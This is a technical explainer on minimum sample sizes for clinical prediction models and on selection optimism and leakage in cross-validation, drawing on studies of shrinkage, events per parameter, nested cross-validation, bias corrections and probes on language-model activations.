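Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, start from the amount of overfitting an analyst will accept. They measure overfitting with a shrinkage factor $S$. Multiplying all the coefficients by $S$ corrects predictions that are too extreme, and $S$ is also the calibration slope to expect in new patients. In one of their examples, a model for deaths among 394 patients with diabetes who were starting dialysis, $S$ was 0.903, so the coefficient for smoking shrank from 0.631 to 0.570.

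The formula relies on the likelihood-ratio statistic, $LR$, which measures how much better the model fits the data than a model with no predictors. A useless parameter improves the fit by chance and raises $LR$ by about 1 on average. With $p$ parameters, about $p$ of the total therefore comes from noise, and the share that reflects real signal is

$$S = 1 - \frac{p}{LR}.$$

Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie proposed this estimate in 1990. For a shrinkage factor of 0.9, $LR$ must be ten times the number of parameters.

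The next step is to work out how many people it takes to reach that value. The Cox-Snell $R^2$ is a measure of fit based on the $LR$ per person. On the data used for fitting it equals $1 - e^{-LR/n}$, which is too high because of overfitting. Its expected value in new patients, written $R^2$ below, is about $S$ times as large. The apparent value is therefore $R^2/S$, which means that $LR = -n\ln(1 - R^2/S)$. Putting this into the formula for $S$ and solving for $n$ gives

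$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}.$$

With 20 parameters and a target of 0.9, $LR$ has to reach 200. If the expected $R^2$ is 0.10, each person adds about 0.118 to $LR$, so the study needs 200/0.118, or about 1,700 people. The table shows how the required sample size depends on the inputs.

| Expected $R^2$ | Event rate | People | Events | EPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 1,698 | 170 | 8.5 |
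| 0.05 | 10% | 3,499 | 350 | 17.5 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 1,698 | 509 | 25.5 |

Halving the expected $R^2$ roughly doubles the required sample size, because each person then provides half as much signal. In the last row, the more common outcome requires more events because a Cox-Snell $R^2$ of 0.10 is a weaker result there, and weak models overfit more. The maximum possible Cox-Snell $R^2$ is 0.48 for an event rate of 10% and 0.71 for 30%. In two clinical applications, Riley and colleagues found a minimum EPP of 4.8 for diagnosing Chagas disease and 23 for predicting a second blood clot.

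Besides limiting shrinkage, the sample must be large enough to estimate the overall risk, keep the average error in individual risks small, and limit optimism in the apparent fit. The last requirement uses Nagelkerke's $R^2$, which is the Cox-Snell value divided by its maximum. Each requirement gives a minimum sample size, and the model needs the largest of the four. For 20 parameters, an event rate of 10% and an expected $R^2$ of 0.10, the four sample sizes are as follows.

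| Requirement | People |
|---|---|
| Overall risk known to within 5 percentage points | 139 |
| Average error in predicted risks of at most 5 points | about 500 |
| Apparent Nagelkerke $R^2$ at most 0.05 too high | about 780 |
| Shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 1,698 |

The shrinkage criterion usually sets the minimum sample size, but not for small models. The hospital's model has three parameters, and the event rate is 30%. If the model reaches 15% of the maximum $R^2$, a cautious default when there are no earlier studies, the shrinkage formula requires 240 patients. Estimating the overall risk to within 5 percentage points requires 323, which would include about 97 readmissions, for an EPP of 32. The hospital's 100 patients satisfy the rule of 10 but are less than a third of the 323 needed to meet both criteria.

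The free pmsampsize package for R and Stata performs all of these calculations except the one for the average error in risks, which has its own web tool.

### Where the formula asks for too few people

The analyst has to guess the expected $R^2$ before collecting any data, and if that guess is too high, the sample will be too small. The formula also gives too small a sample for strong models. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) reports that the calculated sample needs to grow by about 20% if the C-statistic is 0.80, by 50% if it is 0.85 and by 100% if it is 0.90. The approximation behind $S$ assumes that patients provide similar amounts of information about the coefficients, but in a strong model, many patients have risks close to 0 or 1, and their outcomes add little information. Pavlou and colleagues correct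 for this by entering a lower C-statistic. With an event rate of 10% and ten predictors, they would enter 0.804 instead of 0.85.

Missing values are another reason to collect more data. In *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 scenarios in which 10% to 60% of people lacked at least one predictor value. At the calculated minimum sample size, the average calibration slope often fell below the target of 0.9. In some scenarios, a model needed twice as many people to match one built on complete data.

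### Planning for more than the average

A sample size that gives a calibration slope of 0.9 on average can still produce a poor model. Pavlou and colleagues simulated studies with an event rate of 10% and a C-statistic of 0.7, and chose each sample size so that the median slope was 0.9. The slope fell between 0.85 and 1.15 in about 73% of samples with 12 predictors, but in only 54% with four.

The smaller model is less reliable because the standard calculation gives it a smaller sample, in which the slope varies more. The calculation does this because fewer parameters mean less overfitting on average. The four-predictor study needed 2.7 times as many people to raise the probability from 54% to 80%. With 18 or more predictors, the two targets led to similar sample sizes. Small models therefore need a higher EPP than large ones to reach a given reliability, whereas a fixed ratio implies the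 same EPP for both.

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of target "assurance". Two R packages use simulation to calculate the sample size needed to meet it. Pavlou and colleagues' samplesizedev handles regression models, while pmsims, by Shamsutdinova and colleagues, accepts any type of model and any measure of performance. pmsims simulates studies of several sizes, estimates how performance improves with size, and searches for the smallest sample that reaches the target with the chosen probability. The result depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble the real ones.

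### Penalised models

Penalties can only partly make up for a shortage of data. In simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, penalised models predicted more accurately than ordinary logistic regression when the EPV was 5 or 10. Ridge regression had the lowest errors, but it tended to shrink too much, giving calibration slopes above 1. Dropping predictors by significance tests usually made predictions worse, even when half of the candidates were noise.

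But the analyst has to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same small sample. Suppose a model with ten parameters typically has an $LR$ of 50, which gives $S = 0.8$. If chance patterns in one sample raise $LR$ to 70, $S$ rises to 0.86, so the model receives less shrinkage even though it overfits more than usual. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (Martin, Riley and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier simulations that found this pattern in small samples. In its own simulations, which used at least the calculated minimum sample size, penalties still reduced overfitting on average but made performance more variable from sample to sample. It recommends using penalties as well as an adequate sample, not instead of one.

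### Flexible methods and pretrained networks

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, has no fixed list of coefficients to count. Van der Ploeg and colleagues (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, therefore divided events by the number of input variables and measured how many events per variable each method needed. They made 6 to 20 copies of every patient in three medical datasets, gave the copies new simulated outcomes, and trained each method on larger and larger samples. Logistic regression reached a stable C-statistic at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two groups) still showed high optimism with more than 200 events per variable.

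That study measured optimism as the apparent C-statistic minus the C-statistic on separate patients. A random forest that fits its training data almost perfectly can have high optimism by this measure and still predict well, and the forests did about as well on the separate patients as logistic regression did. The results are good evidence against trusting a forest's apparent score, but weaker evidence that forests need ten times as much data to be useful. The copies also make the results harder to interpret, because the separate patients often had exactly the same predictor values as patients in the training sample.

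Probes are classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and they have an even lower EPP. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam emails. The language model they used, Gemma-2-9b, has 3,584 activations at each position in the text, so a linear probe trained on ten spam emails has an EPP of about 0.003.

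They compared training sets with equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails to sets with 1,750 ordinary emails. With one to ten spam emails, the extra ordinary emails raised the five best probes' AUC on held-out emails by an average of 0.045. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the gain disappeared. This fits the way variance depends on the numbers of events and non-events. With ten spam emails, going from ten ordinary emails to 1,750 roughly halves the variance of a comparison between the two groups, but any further reduction has to come from more spam.

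Such probes can work at an EPP far too low for ordinary logistic regression because they use penalties and the language model already largely separates spam from other text. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the language model itself could classify correctly, and they warn that success on spam may not carry over to subtler problems.

Tabular foundation models are another attempt to make predictions from little data. These neural networks, pretrained on millions of simulated tables, read a table of patients as a prompt and return risks for new patients without fitting any parameters. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three of them with a penalised logistic regression in a preregistered simulation. The 48 main scenarios had eight predictors, 200 to 3,000 patients, and event rates of 3%, 10% or 30%. With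 200 patients and a 3% event rate, there were about six events, or 0.75 per predictor.

At that size the foundation models had a clear advantage. The logistic model's predictions were far too extreme, with a median slope of 0.53 in the simplest version of the scenario, while all three foundation models had slopes closer to 1. In most of the other main scenarios, their slopes were about as good as the logistic model's. Ebrahim also ran 1,000 randomly chosen designs with up to 30 predictors. The foundation models predicted risks clearly more accurately in 25% to 38% of these designs, mostly small ones with many predictors, and clearly less accurately in none. Pretraining therefore seems to help when the EPP is very low.

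Using a foundation model did not remove the need for data. Ebrahim counted a model as calibrated if its average risk, intercept and slope were all close to their ideal values. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 30%, or about 112 events per variable, logistic regression and the two better foundation models each produced a calibrated model in only 75% to 83% of samples. At an event rate of 3%, or about 11 events per variable, they did so in 35% to 50% of samples. The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did much worse at its default settings.

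### EPP in published models

Many published models fall short of even the old rule. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 models that predict violent behaviour. Twenty had an EPV below 10, five were between 10 and 20, and six were above 20, the minimum the reviewers considered suitable for machine learning. The papers describing the other nine did not give enough information to calculate the EPV.

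Reporting was even poorer in the 48 cancer studies reviewed by Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2025) in *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data*. None justified its sample size, 26 did not report the number of events, and 24 did not report the number of candidate predictors. The models in these studies combine microscope images with thousands of molecular measurements. Jennings and colleagues consider the rule of 10 inappropriate for such models and note that no clear minimum has replaced it.

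### Low EPP does not bias an honest cross-validation

A low EPP predicts overfitting and unstable estimates, but it does not by itself make a cross-validated score too good. For example, a model with 20 parameters, fitted to 300 people with an event rate of 10%, has 30 events and an EPP of 1.5. If the expected $R^2$ is 0.10, solving the shrinkage formula for $S$ gives a calibration slope of about 0.62 in new patients, which is severe overfitting. In ten-fold cross-validation, each temporary model trains on 270 people, and the same calculation gives a slope of about 0.60. The formula is only rough in such a small sample, but it suggests that the cross-validated estimate is slightly pessimistic, as in least squares.

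A low EPP makes the score more variable. With 30 events, each of the ten folds contains three, so a few unusual patients can change the result. An analyst who tries many models is then more likely to choose one that scored well by chance.

Most studies in the violence review used K-fold cross-validation, so the review's low EPVs do not show that its C-statistics, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, are too high. A more specific warning sign is that researchers chose the starting predictors for eight of the models by testing each predictor against the outcome, which is leakage if done on all the data before making the folds.

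## What happens when the same folds choose the model and score it?

Suppose an analyst tries 20 models on the same ten folds, picks the one with the highest cross-validated accuracy, and reports that accuracy as its expected performance. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, call this flat cross-validation. Each of the 20 scores may be unbiased on its own, but the highest overestimates its model's performance on average. This overestimate is selection optimism, and it arises even if no model had access to its test cases.

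### Why the best of several honest scores is too high

The score of model $m$ is $s_m = \mu_m + Z_m$, where $\mu_m$ is its true accuracy and $Z_m$ is noise with mean zero. If model $b$ has the highest true accuracy, the top score is never below $s_b$, and it is above $s_b$ whenever another model scores higher. The top score is therefore at least $\mu_b$ on average. The chosen model's true accuracy is at most $\mu_b$, so its score is too high on average unless the same model always scores highest.

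The excess is easiest to see when no model has any skill. If 20 models with a true accuracy of 50% are scored on 100 independent cases, half of them events, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal variables is on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean, so the highest score is expected to be $50 + 5 \times 1.87$, or about 59%.

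In practice the scores are correlated, because the same folds test every model and some cases are easy for all of them. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the noise splits into a shared part $A$ and a separate part $B_m$ for each model:

$$Z_m = \sigma\big(\sqrt{r}\,A + \sqrt{1-r}\,B_m\big).$$

The shared part shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which model scores highest, and it averages zero. The expected excess is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\;a_M$, where $a_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ independent standard normal variables. The table gives the expected accuracy of the best model when none has any skill and the standard error is 5 points.

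| Models compared | $a_M$ | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% | 54.1% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59.3% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2% | 61.5% | 55.1% |

Most of the excess comes from the first few comparisons. With independent scores, going from one model to 20 adds nine points to the excess, and going from 20 to 1,000 adds only seven more. Four times as many cases would halve every excess in the table. The excess is also smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest, because chance then seldom determines which model is selected.

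### Experiments on pure noise

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect in simulated gene-expression data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 samples from each of two classes and 6,000 features unrelated to the class. On each dataset they trained a shrunken-centroids classifier, which pulls each class's average profile towards the overall mean and then assigns a sample to the class whose profile is nearer. They tuned only the amount of shrinkage, choosing the value with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error.

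That lowest error averaged 37.8%, although the true error was 50%. In 18.5% of the datasets it was below 30%, which could easily be mistaken for a real finding. A support vector machine with two settings tuned by leave-one-out had an average error of 41.7% on the same kind of data.

Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, tried up to a million classifiers on 100 cases with random labels, using a shortcut formula for leave-one-out cross-validation. The best leave-one-out accuracy rose with the number of classifiers tried.

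| Classifiers tried | Best leave-one-out accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 74.8% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 83.2% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 85.6% | 50% |

These accuracies are higher than those in the earlier table, but they follow the same formula. Dividing each excess by $a_M$ gives an effective standard error between 7.3 and 7.7 points in all six rows, rather than 5. A likely reason is that leave-one-out models are nearly identical, so their predictions tend to be right or wrong together. Baygin and colleagues list this as one reason leave-one-out scores can vary a lot.

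Rao and colleagues also had this problem in their own work detecting colon polyps in CT scans. Their first classifier used 14 features, chosen largely on medical advice. It found 94% of polyps in leave-one-out tests and did equally well on newly collected scans. They then added 20 candidate features with less medical motivation and repeated the selection. The new classifier also used 14 features and found 100% of polyps in leave-one-out tests, with a similar number of false alarms, but it did significantly worse on separate test scans. Limiting the final model to 14 features did not prevent this, because the search had more features to choose from.

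### How large the bias can be

The noise in real scores may not be normally distributed. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the largest bias that any noise could produce. The bounds depend on the number of candidates $M$ and on $V$, the sum of the variances of their scores. For 20 models with a standard error of 5 points each, $V = 20 \times 25 = 500$ and $\sqrt V = 22.4$ points. The last column of the table shows the result for models with no skill.

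| Noise in the scores | Largest possible bias | Best of 20, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same distribution | $\frac{M-1}{\sqrt{M(2M-1)}}\sqrt V$ | 65.2% |
| Independent | $\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{2M}}\,\sqrt V$ | 65.4% |
| No pair negatively correlated | $\frac{M-1}{M}\sqrt V$ | 71.2% |
| Any dependence | $\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}}\,\sqrt V$ | 71.8% |

The first and last bounds date from 1954 and 1985. Viakhirev and colleagues proved the two in the middle and checked all their theorems in Lean. Each bound is sharp, meaning that some pattern of noise reaches it. In the pattern for the last row, one model, drawn at random, scores 71.8% and the other 19 score 48.9%. Every model then averages 50% with a standard error of 5 points, but the best score is always 71.8%.

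The ceiling is higher for positively correlated scores than for independent ones, even though correlation reduced the bias in the earlier formula. This is because the third row covers every kind of noise without negative correlations, including lottery-like patterns that real scores hardly ever follow. The bounds are useful as guarantees but poor as predictions. In 448 settings that Viakhirev and colleagues tested, the average luck of the luckiest candidate was typically 37% of the ceiling when all candidates shared test cases and 75% when each had its own.

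The same experiments measured how much it helps to test every candidate on the same cases. In one of them, Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight ways of prompting and sampling from a single language model, using 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best accuracy was too high by 3.1 points on average. When each answered its own eight questions, it was too high by 18.9 points. Each score is about 2.8 times as noisy with an eighth as many questions. Separate questions also let some candidates get easier ones than others, whereas the luck of getting easy or hard shared questions affects every candidate and cancels when they are compared. Sharing questions also led to a better choice, since the winner was 0.4 points below the best available candidate instead of 2.5.

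Across the settings, scoring each model on separate test cases typically produced 4.85 times as much optimism as scoring all models on the same ones, for the same total number of cases. The experiments redrew only the test questions and never retrained a model, so they leave out noise from training. Analysts who compare models by cross-validation should still use the same folds for all of them.

### Tuning can make the model worse

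Selection can harm the model as well as its score, as Cawley and Talbot showed with 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each. They used a kernel classifier, which classifies a case by its similarity to the training cases. It had three tuning settings: a penalty and a weight for each of the two features. An optimiser adjusted these settings step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validated squared error.

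Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, the cross-validated error fell throughout the 100 steps. The error on new cases fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. By then the optimiser was overfitting the tuning settings, rather than the coefficients, to chance patterns in the 64 cases. The classifier was flexible enough for the task. When Cawley and Talbot trained it on 4,096 cases and tuned it on the true error, it misclassified 12.50% of cases, close to the minimum possible of 12.38%.

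Cawley and Talbot found the same problem in 13 benchmark datasets, most of them real. They compared two versions of the classifier, a simple one with a single similarity setting for all features and a richer one with a separate setting for each feature, and tuned both by minimising the leave-one-out PRESS statistic. The simple version is a special case of the richer one, so with perfect tuning the richer one could never do worse. The table shows four of the results.

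| Dataset | Training cases | PRESS, simple | PRESS, richer | Test error, simple | Test error, richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 170 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| German credit | 700 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Image segments | 1,300 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The richer version had the lower leave-one-out score (PRESS) on 11 of the 13 datasets but the higher test error on 10. On eight datasets both were true, so an analyst choosing by PRESS would have picked the worse classifier. The richer version's test error was significantly lower on only one dataset, the image segments, which had the most training cases.

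Cawley and Talbot then measured how much tuning inflates the reported score. They tuned the simple classifier once on all the data and ran ten-fold cross-validation with the settings fixed, then compared the result with repeating the tuning inside every fold. For breast cancer, the error was 26.28% with tuning outside the folds and 27.47% with tuning inside. Tuning outside the folds gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by a median of 0.2 percentage points. This difference is small, but the classifier had only two settings to tune, and competing methods often differ by just as little. On the breast cancer data, three classifiers with tuning repeated in every fold had errors between 26.5% and 26.7%, so the bias of 1.19 points was several times the difference between them.

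The bias can also change which method looks best. A popular protocol for these benchmarks tuned each classifier on the first five of 100 training samples and used the median settings for all 100. With this protocol, the kernel classifier looked significantly better than two rivals that had been tuned afresh on each sample, but the three performed about equally when all three were tuned afresh. Part of the bias remained even when Cawley and Talbot used separate data for every training and test set, because the median of five sets of settings is more stable than the settings from a single sample. The protocol therefore scored a better-tuned model than an analyst with one sample would get.

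### How often does hyper-parameter search go too far?

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for the same pattern in the published records of several large tuning experiments. The current choice at any point in a search is the configuration with the best validation score so far. They define overtuning as the test error of the current choice minus the lowest test error of any earlier choice. Relative overtuning is this difference divided by the largest improvement in test error achieved in the search. If the first configuration has a test error of 20%, a later choice has 16% and the final choice has 17%, relative overtuning is 1/4. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

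About 60% of searches had no overtuning, and about 10% had a value above 1. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches that hardly improved on the first configuration at any point. Some experiments had almost no overtuning, while in others it affected more than half of the searches.

Schneider and colleagues then analysed 14,400 random searches, each of which tried 500 configurations on a yes-or-no outcome. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single held-out fifth of the data, cut the odds of overtuning by 38%. It also made the winning score less optimistic. For a penalised linear model with 500 cases, the estimated gap between validation and test accuracy in their regression was 3.0 points with a single split, 1.0 with five-fold cross-validation and 0.2 with five repeats. For CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees and has more room to overfit,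 the gaps were 5.1, 3.1 and 2.3 points.

One proposed remedy is to draw a new random split for every configuration. With a single held-out validation set and AUC as the metric, this led to slightly better choices but widened the gap between the chosen configuration's validation and test AUC by 0.055. The formula for correlated scores suggests that the gap widens because new splits remove much of the luck that the configurations would otherwise share, so the highest score rises further above the true performance. The choice can still improve because one unrepresentative split no longer skews the whole search. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, a 2024 paper on tuning data preparation, notes that researchers have no commonly agreed solution to overtuning.

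Small validation gains are the least reliable. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, simulated the common practice of replacing a model whenever a new version has a better validation score. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the replacements were no better than the old model on separate data. Among replacements with a validation gain of half a point or less, the figure was 38% to 64%, compared with 0% to 4% for gains above two points. Sunaryono proposes choosing the new version on some folds, testing it on another, and accepting it only if the lower confidence limit of the gain exceeds a set margin. This cut the share of replacements that brought no improvement to at most 1.7%.

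### Nested cross-validation step by step

The standard way to keep tuning from inflating the score is to repeat the tuning inside every fold, which requires two loops. Suppose the hospital analyst wants to choose among 20 penalty strengths for a model fitted to the 100 patients.

1. The analyst deals the patients into ten outer folds and sets the first one aside.
2. The analyst divides the other 90 patients into five inner folds and uses ordinary cross-validation on them to score each of the 20 penalties.
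3. The analyst picks the penalty with the best inner score, refits the model with it to all 90 patients, and discards the inner scores.
4. The refitted model predicts the ten patients in the outer fold, and the analyst records the losses.
5. The analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other nine outer folds and averages the 100 losses. This average is the nested estimate.
6. To build the final model, the analyst runs steps 2 and 3 once more on all 100 patients.

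The patients in an outer fold do not influence the penalty or the coefficients of the model that predicts them, so selection optimism disappears. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone described this method in 1974 as the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

The nested score estimates the performance of the whole procedure of tuning the penalty and fitting the model, rather than of any one penalty. This often confuses people, because each of the ten outer rounds may produce a different penalty. The final model's penalty comes from step 6, which is the same search that flat cross-validation performs, so nesting changes the reported score but not the final model. If the penalties vary widely across the outer rounds, the data don't determine the penalty well, but that alone doesn't make the nested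 score wrong.

On the pure-noise data, Varma and Simon's nested error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, compared with 37.8% for flat cross-validation and a true error of 50%. Their use of leave-one-out in the outer loop is a more likely cause of the 4.2-point excess than the one they give, training on 39 samples instead of 40, because more data can't help when there is nothing to learn. Removing one sample from two classes of 20 leaves its own class with 19, which biases the prediction towards the other class. Stratified outer folds largely avoid this. In separate noise simulations, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that nested estimates stayed at chance level at every sample size tested.

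Nested cross-validation protects only against optimism from choices made in the inner loop. An analyst who runs it for five algorithms and reports the best of the five scores is again taking the maximum of several noisy scores. Letting the inner loop choose the algorithm as well as its settings avoids this. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, which warns against reporting the best of 124 variants of classifiers, describes this approach as possible in theory but computationally demanding and hard to interpret.

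### When is nesting worth the cost?

Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits in nested cross-validation as $K_o(K_i|\Lambda| + 1)$, where $K_o$ and $K_i$ are the numbers of outer and inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ is the number of configurations. The hospital analyst needs $10 \times (5 \times 20 + 1) = 1{,}010$ fits for the nested estimate, plus 101 for the final model. A flat five-fold search needs only those 101. The extra fits take seconds for a penalised regression on 100 patients, but they can make nesting impractical for a large neural network.

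Wainer and Cawley argue that the extra fits in nested cross-validation are often unnecessary when the goal is to choose a classifier. They compared 12 algorithms on 115 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They used half of each dataset to choose one algorithm by flat five-fold cross-validation and one by nested cross-validation with five folds in each loop, then tested both on the other half. The two methods usually chose the same algorithm or two that were almost equally accurate. The typical difference in accuracy was smaller than the error of the nested estimate, which Wainer and Cawley used as their threshold for practical relevance.

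Choosing an algorithm by its flat score makes sense if selection optimism is about the same for every algorithm, since raising all the scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The optimism can differ when some algorithms have many more settings than others, and Wainer and Cawley limit their conclusion to algorithms with few settings. That excludes cases like Cawley and Talbot's richer kernel, which has one setting per feature. Wainer and Cawley also defend the flat score only for choosing an algorithm. They agree that it is too high, so an analyst who uses it to choose still needs another estimate to report.

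Nesting is also unnecessary when there is nothing to choose. Baygin and colleagues expect it to add little for a model that is fully specified in advance and tested once on a large untouched dataset.

### Correcting the lowest error without refitting

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, proposed a correction that uses only the fold errors from a flat search. Let $e_k(\theta)$ be the error of setting $\theta$ in fold $k$, $\hat\theta$ the setting with the lowest average error, and $\hat\theta_k$ the setting that happens to be best in fold $k$. The estimated bias is

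$$\widehat{\text{Bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[e_k(\hat\theta) - e_k(\hat\theta_k)\big].$$

If the chosen setting has an error of 12% in the first fold and another setting has an error of 8%, the difference for that fold is 4 percentage points. The analyst averages these differences over the folds and adds the result to the lowest cross-validated error.

In their example, a classifier distinguished brain tumours from healthy tissue using 4,718 gene measurements on 64 samples. The lowest ten-fold cross-validation error was 4.7%, and adding the correction of 2.7 points raised it to 7.4%. The error on 64 other samples was 8%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

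The correction can also be much too large. With 40 cases, 1,000 features and no signal, the lowest ten-fold error of a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 43.0%, and the correction raised it to 57.7%, although the true error was 50%. Tibshirani and Tibshirani suspected the small folds, which had only four cases each. The number of folds also seems to matter. Suppose all the settings are equally good and the noise is normal, so that the true bias is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\,a_M$. The error in a single fold is $\sqrt K$ times as noisy as the average over $K$ folds, so the lowest error in a fold is, on average, $\sqrt K$ times as far below the true error as the lowest cross-validated error is. The correction therefore averages $\sqrt K - 1$ times the true bias, which is 2.2 times for ten folds and 1.2 times for five.

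The simulation results are close to these values. For nearest neighbours, the correction was 2.1 times the true bias with ten folds and 1.3 times with five. It was more accurate for some other classifiers, such as shrunken centroids, where it raised the average error estimate from 38.4% to 51.1%. The correction can never be negative, so it makes the estimate too pessimistic when there is little optimism to remove. With five folds it is a reasonable quick check but not a substitute for nested cross-validation.

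### Bootstrapping the choice

A second correction imitates the selection step directly. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) starts from a table of the held-out predictions from a flat search, with one row per patient and one column per configuration. The analyst draws 100 rows at random with replacement, finds the configuration that scores best on them, and scores it on the patients who were not drawn, about 37 of the 100 on average. The corrected estimate is the average of these scores over many repetitions. As in nested cross-validation, each chosen configuration is scored on patients who were not used to choose it, but this method fits no new models.

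The method works with any measure of performance, including the C-statistic. In its developers' comparisons, it had less bias and less variance than both nested cross-validation and the Tibshirani correction. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster version that draws whole folds instead of patients. Both versions need the held-out predictions of every configuration the analyst tried, so they can't correct for models the analyst tried earlier and deleted.

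### Confidence intervals after a choice

Selection also makes confidence intervals miss the true value too often. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (Karim, 2026) examines the case where researchers build several scores for predicting survival from patients' other illnesses, keep the best one, and claim that it has a higher C-statistic than a standard score. They usually correct the C-statistic of the chosen score with a bootstrap that estimates how much that score overfits, as if it were the only one they had tried.

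In every resample, Karim's selection-aware bootstrap refits all the candidates, picks the best one again, and measures how much that model's C-statistic drops on the original data. The standard score stays fixed. The table shows how often 95% intervals for the difference in C-statistics contained the true value in simulations with 150 patients and equally good candidates.

| Candidates | Standard correction | Selection-aware bootstrap |
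|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |
| 20 | 78% | 92% |
| 100 | 70% | 91% |

When the new score was no better than the standard one, researchers who had 100 candidates and used the standard correction would have declared it superior about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

A larger study does not solve this problem. The selection optimism and the width of the interval both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the interval stays off-centre by the same fraction of its width. With 20 candidates, the standard correction's coverage was 78% with 100 patients and 79% with 300, and it did not recover in further simulations with up to 2,000.

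Equally good candidates are the hardest case, because the choice among them depends only on chance. Even when the candidates differed in quality, the standard intervals covered the true performance only 77% to 81% of the time with 100 candidates. Cross-validation that repeated the model selection in every fold gave intervals with 92% to 93% coverage, as good as the selection-aware bootstrap, provided that the width of the intervals reflected the variation between folds.

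## Which steps taken before the split make cross-validation optimistic?

Cross-validation is optimistic when a step before the split uses the held-out outcomes, even if the tuning is repeated inside every fold. Suppose the hospital analyst compares 30 laboratory values with readmission in all 100 patients, keeps the best three, and only then splits the patients into folds. Each held-out patient's data has then influenced which predictors are in the model tested on that patient. This leakage lets overfitting improve the cross-validated score as well as the apparent one.

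The covariance formula for optimism explains how. It holds for any prediction of $y_i$, including a held-out one. Compared with the error on new outcomes for the same patients, a cross-validated squared error is therefore too low by

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat y_i^{(-k(i))},\, y_i\big).$$

If the patients are independent and the analyst fits every step using only the training folds, the covariance between each patient's outcome and held-out prediction is zero, because the outcome has no influence on the prediction. Choosing predictors on all the data makes these covariances positive. The analyst can check whether a step leaks outcomes by asking whether a held-out patient's prediction would change if that patient's outcome had been different.

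### 5,000 random predictors

A standard textbook example has 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors, all random numbers unrelated to the class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. The analyst computes each predictor's correlation with the class in all 50 cases and keeps the 100 predictors with the highest correlations. The analyst then cross-validates a one-nearest-neighbour classifier that uses those 100 predictors. Over 50 simulated datasets, the cross-validated error averaged 3%.

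A predictor gets into the top 100 only if it happens to correlate with the class across the 50 cases, and the correlation usually holds within any one fold too. In ten cases drawn at random, the chosen predictors had an average correlation with the class of about 0.28, when it should have been zero.

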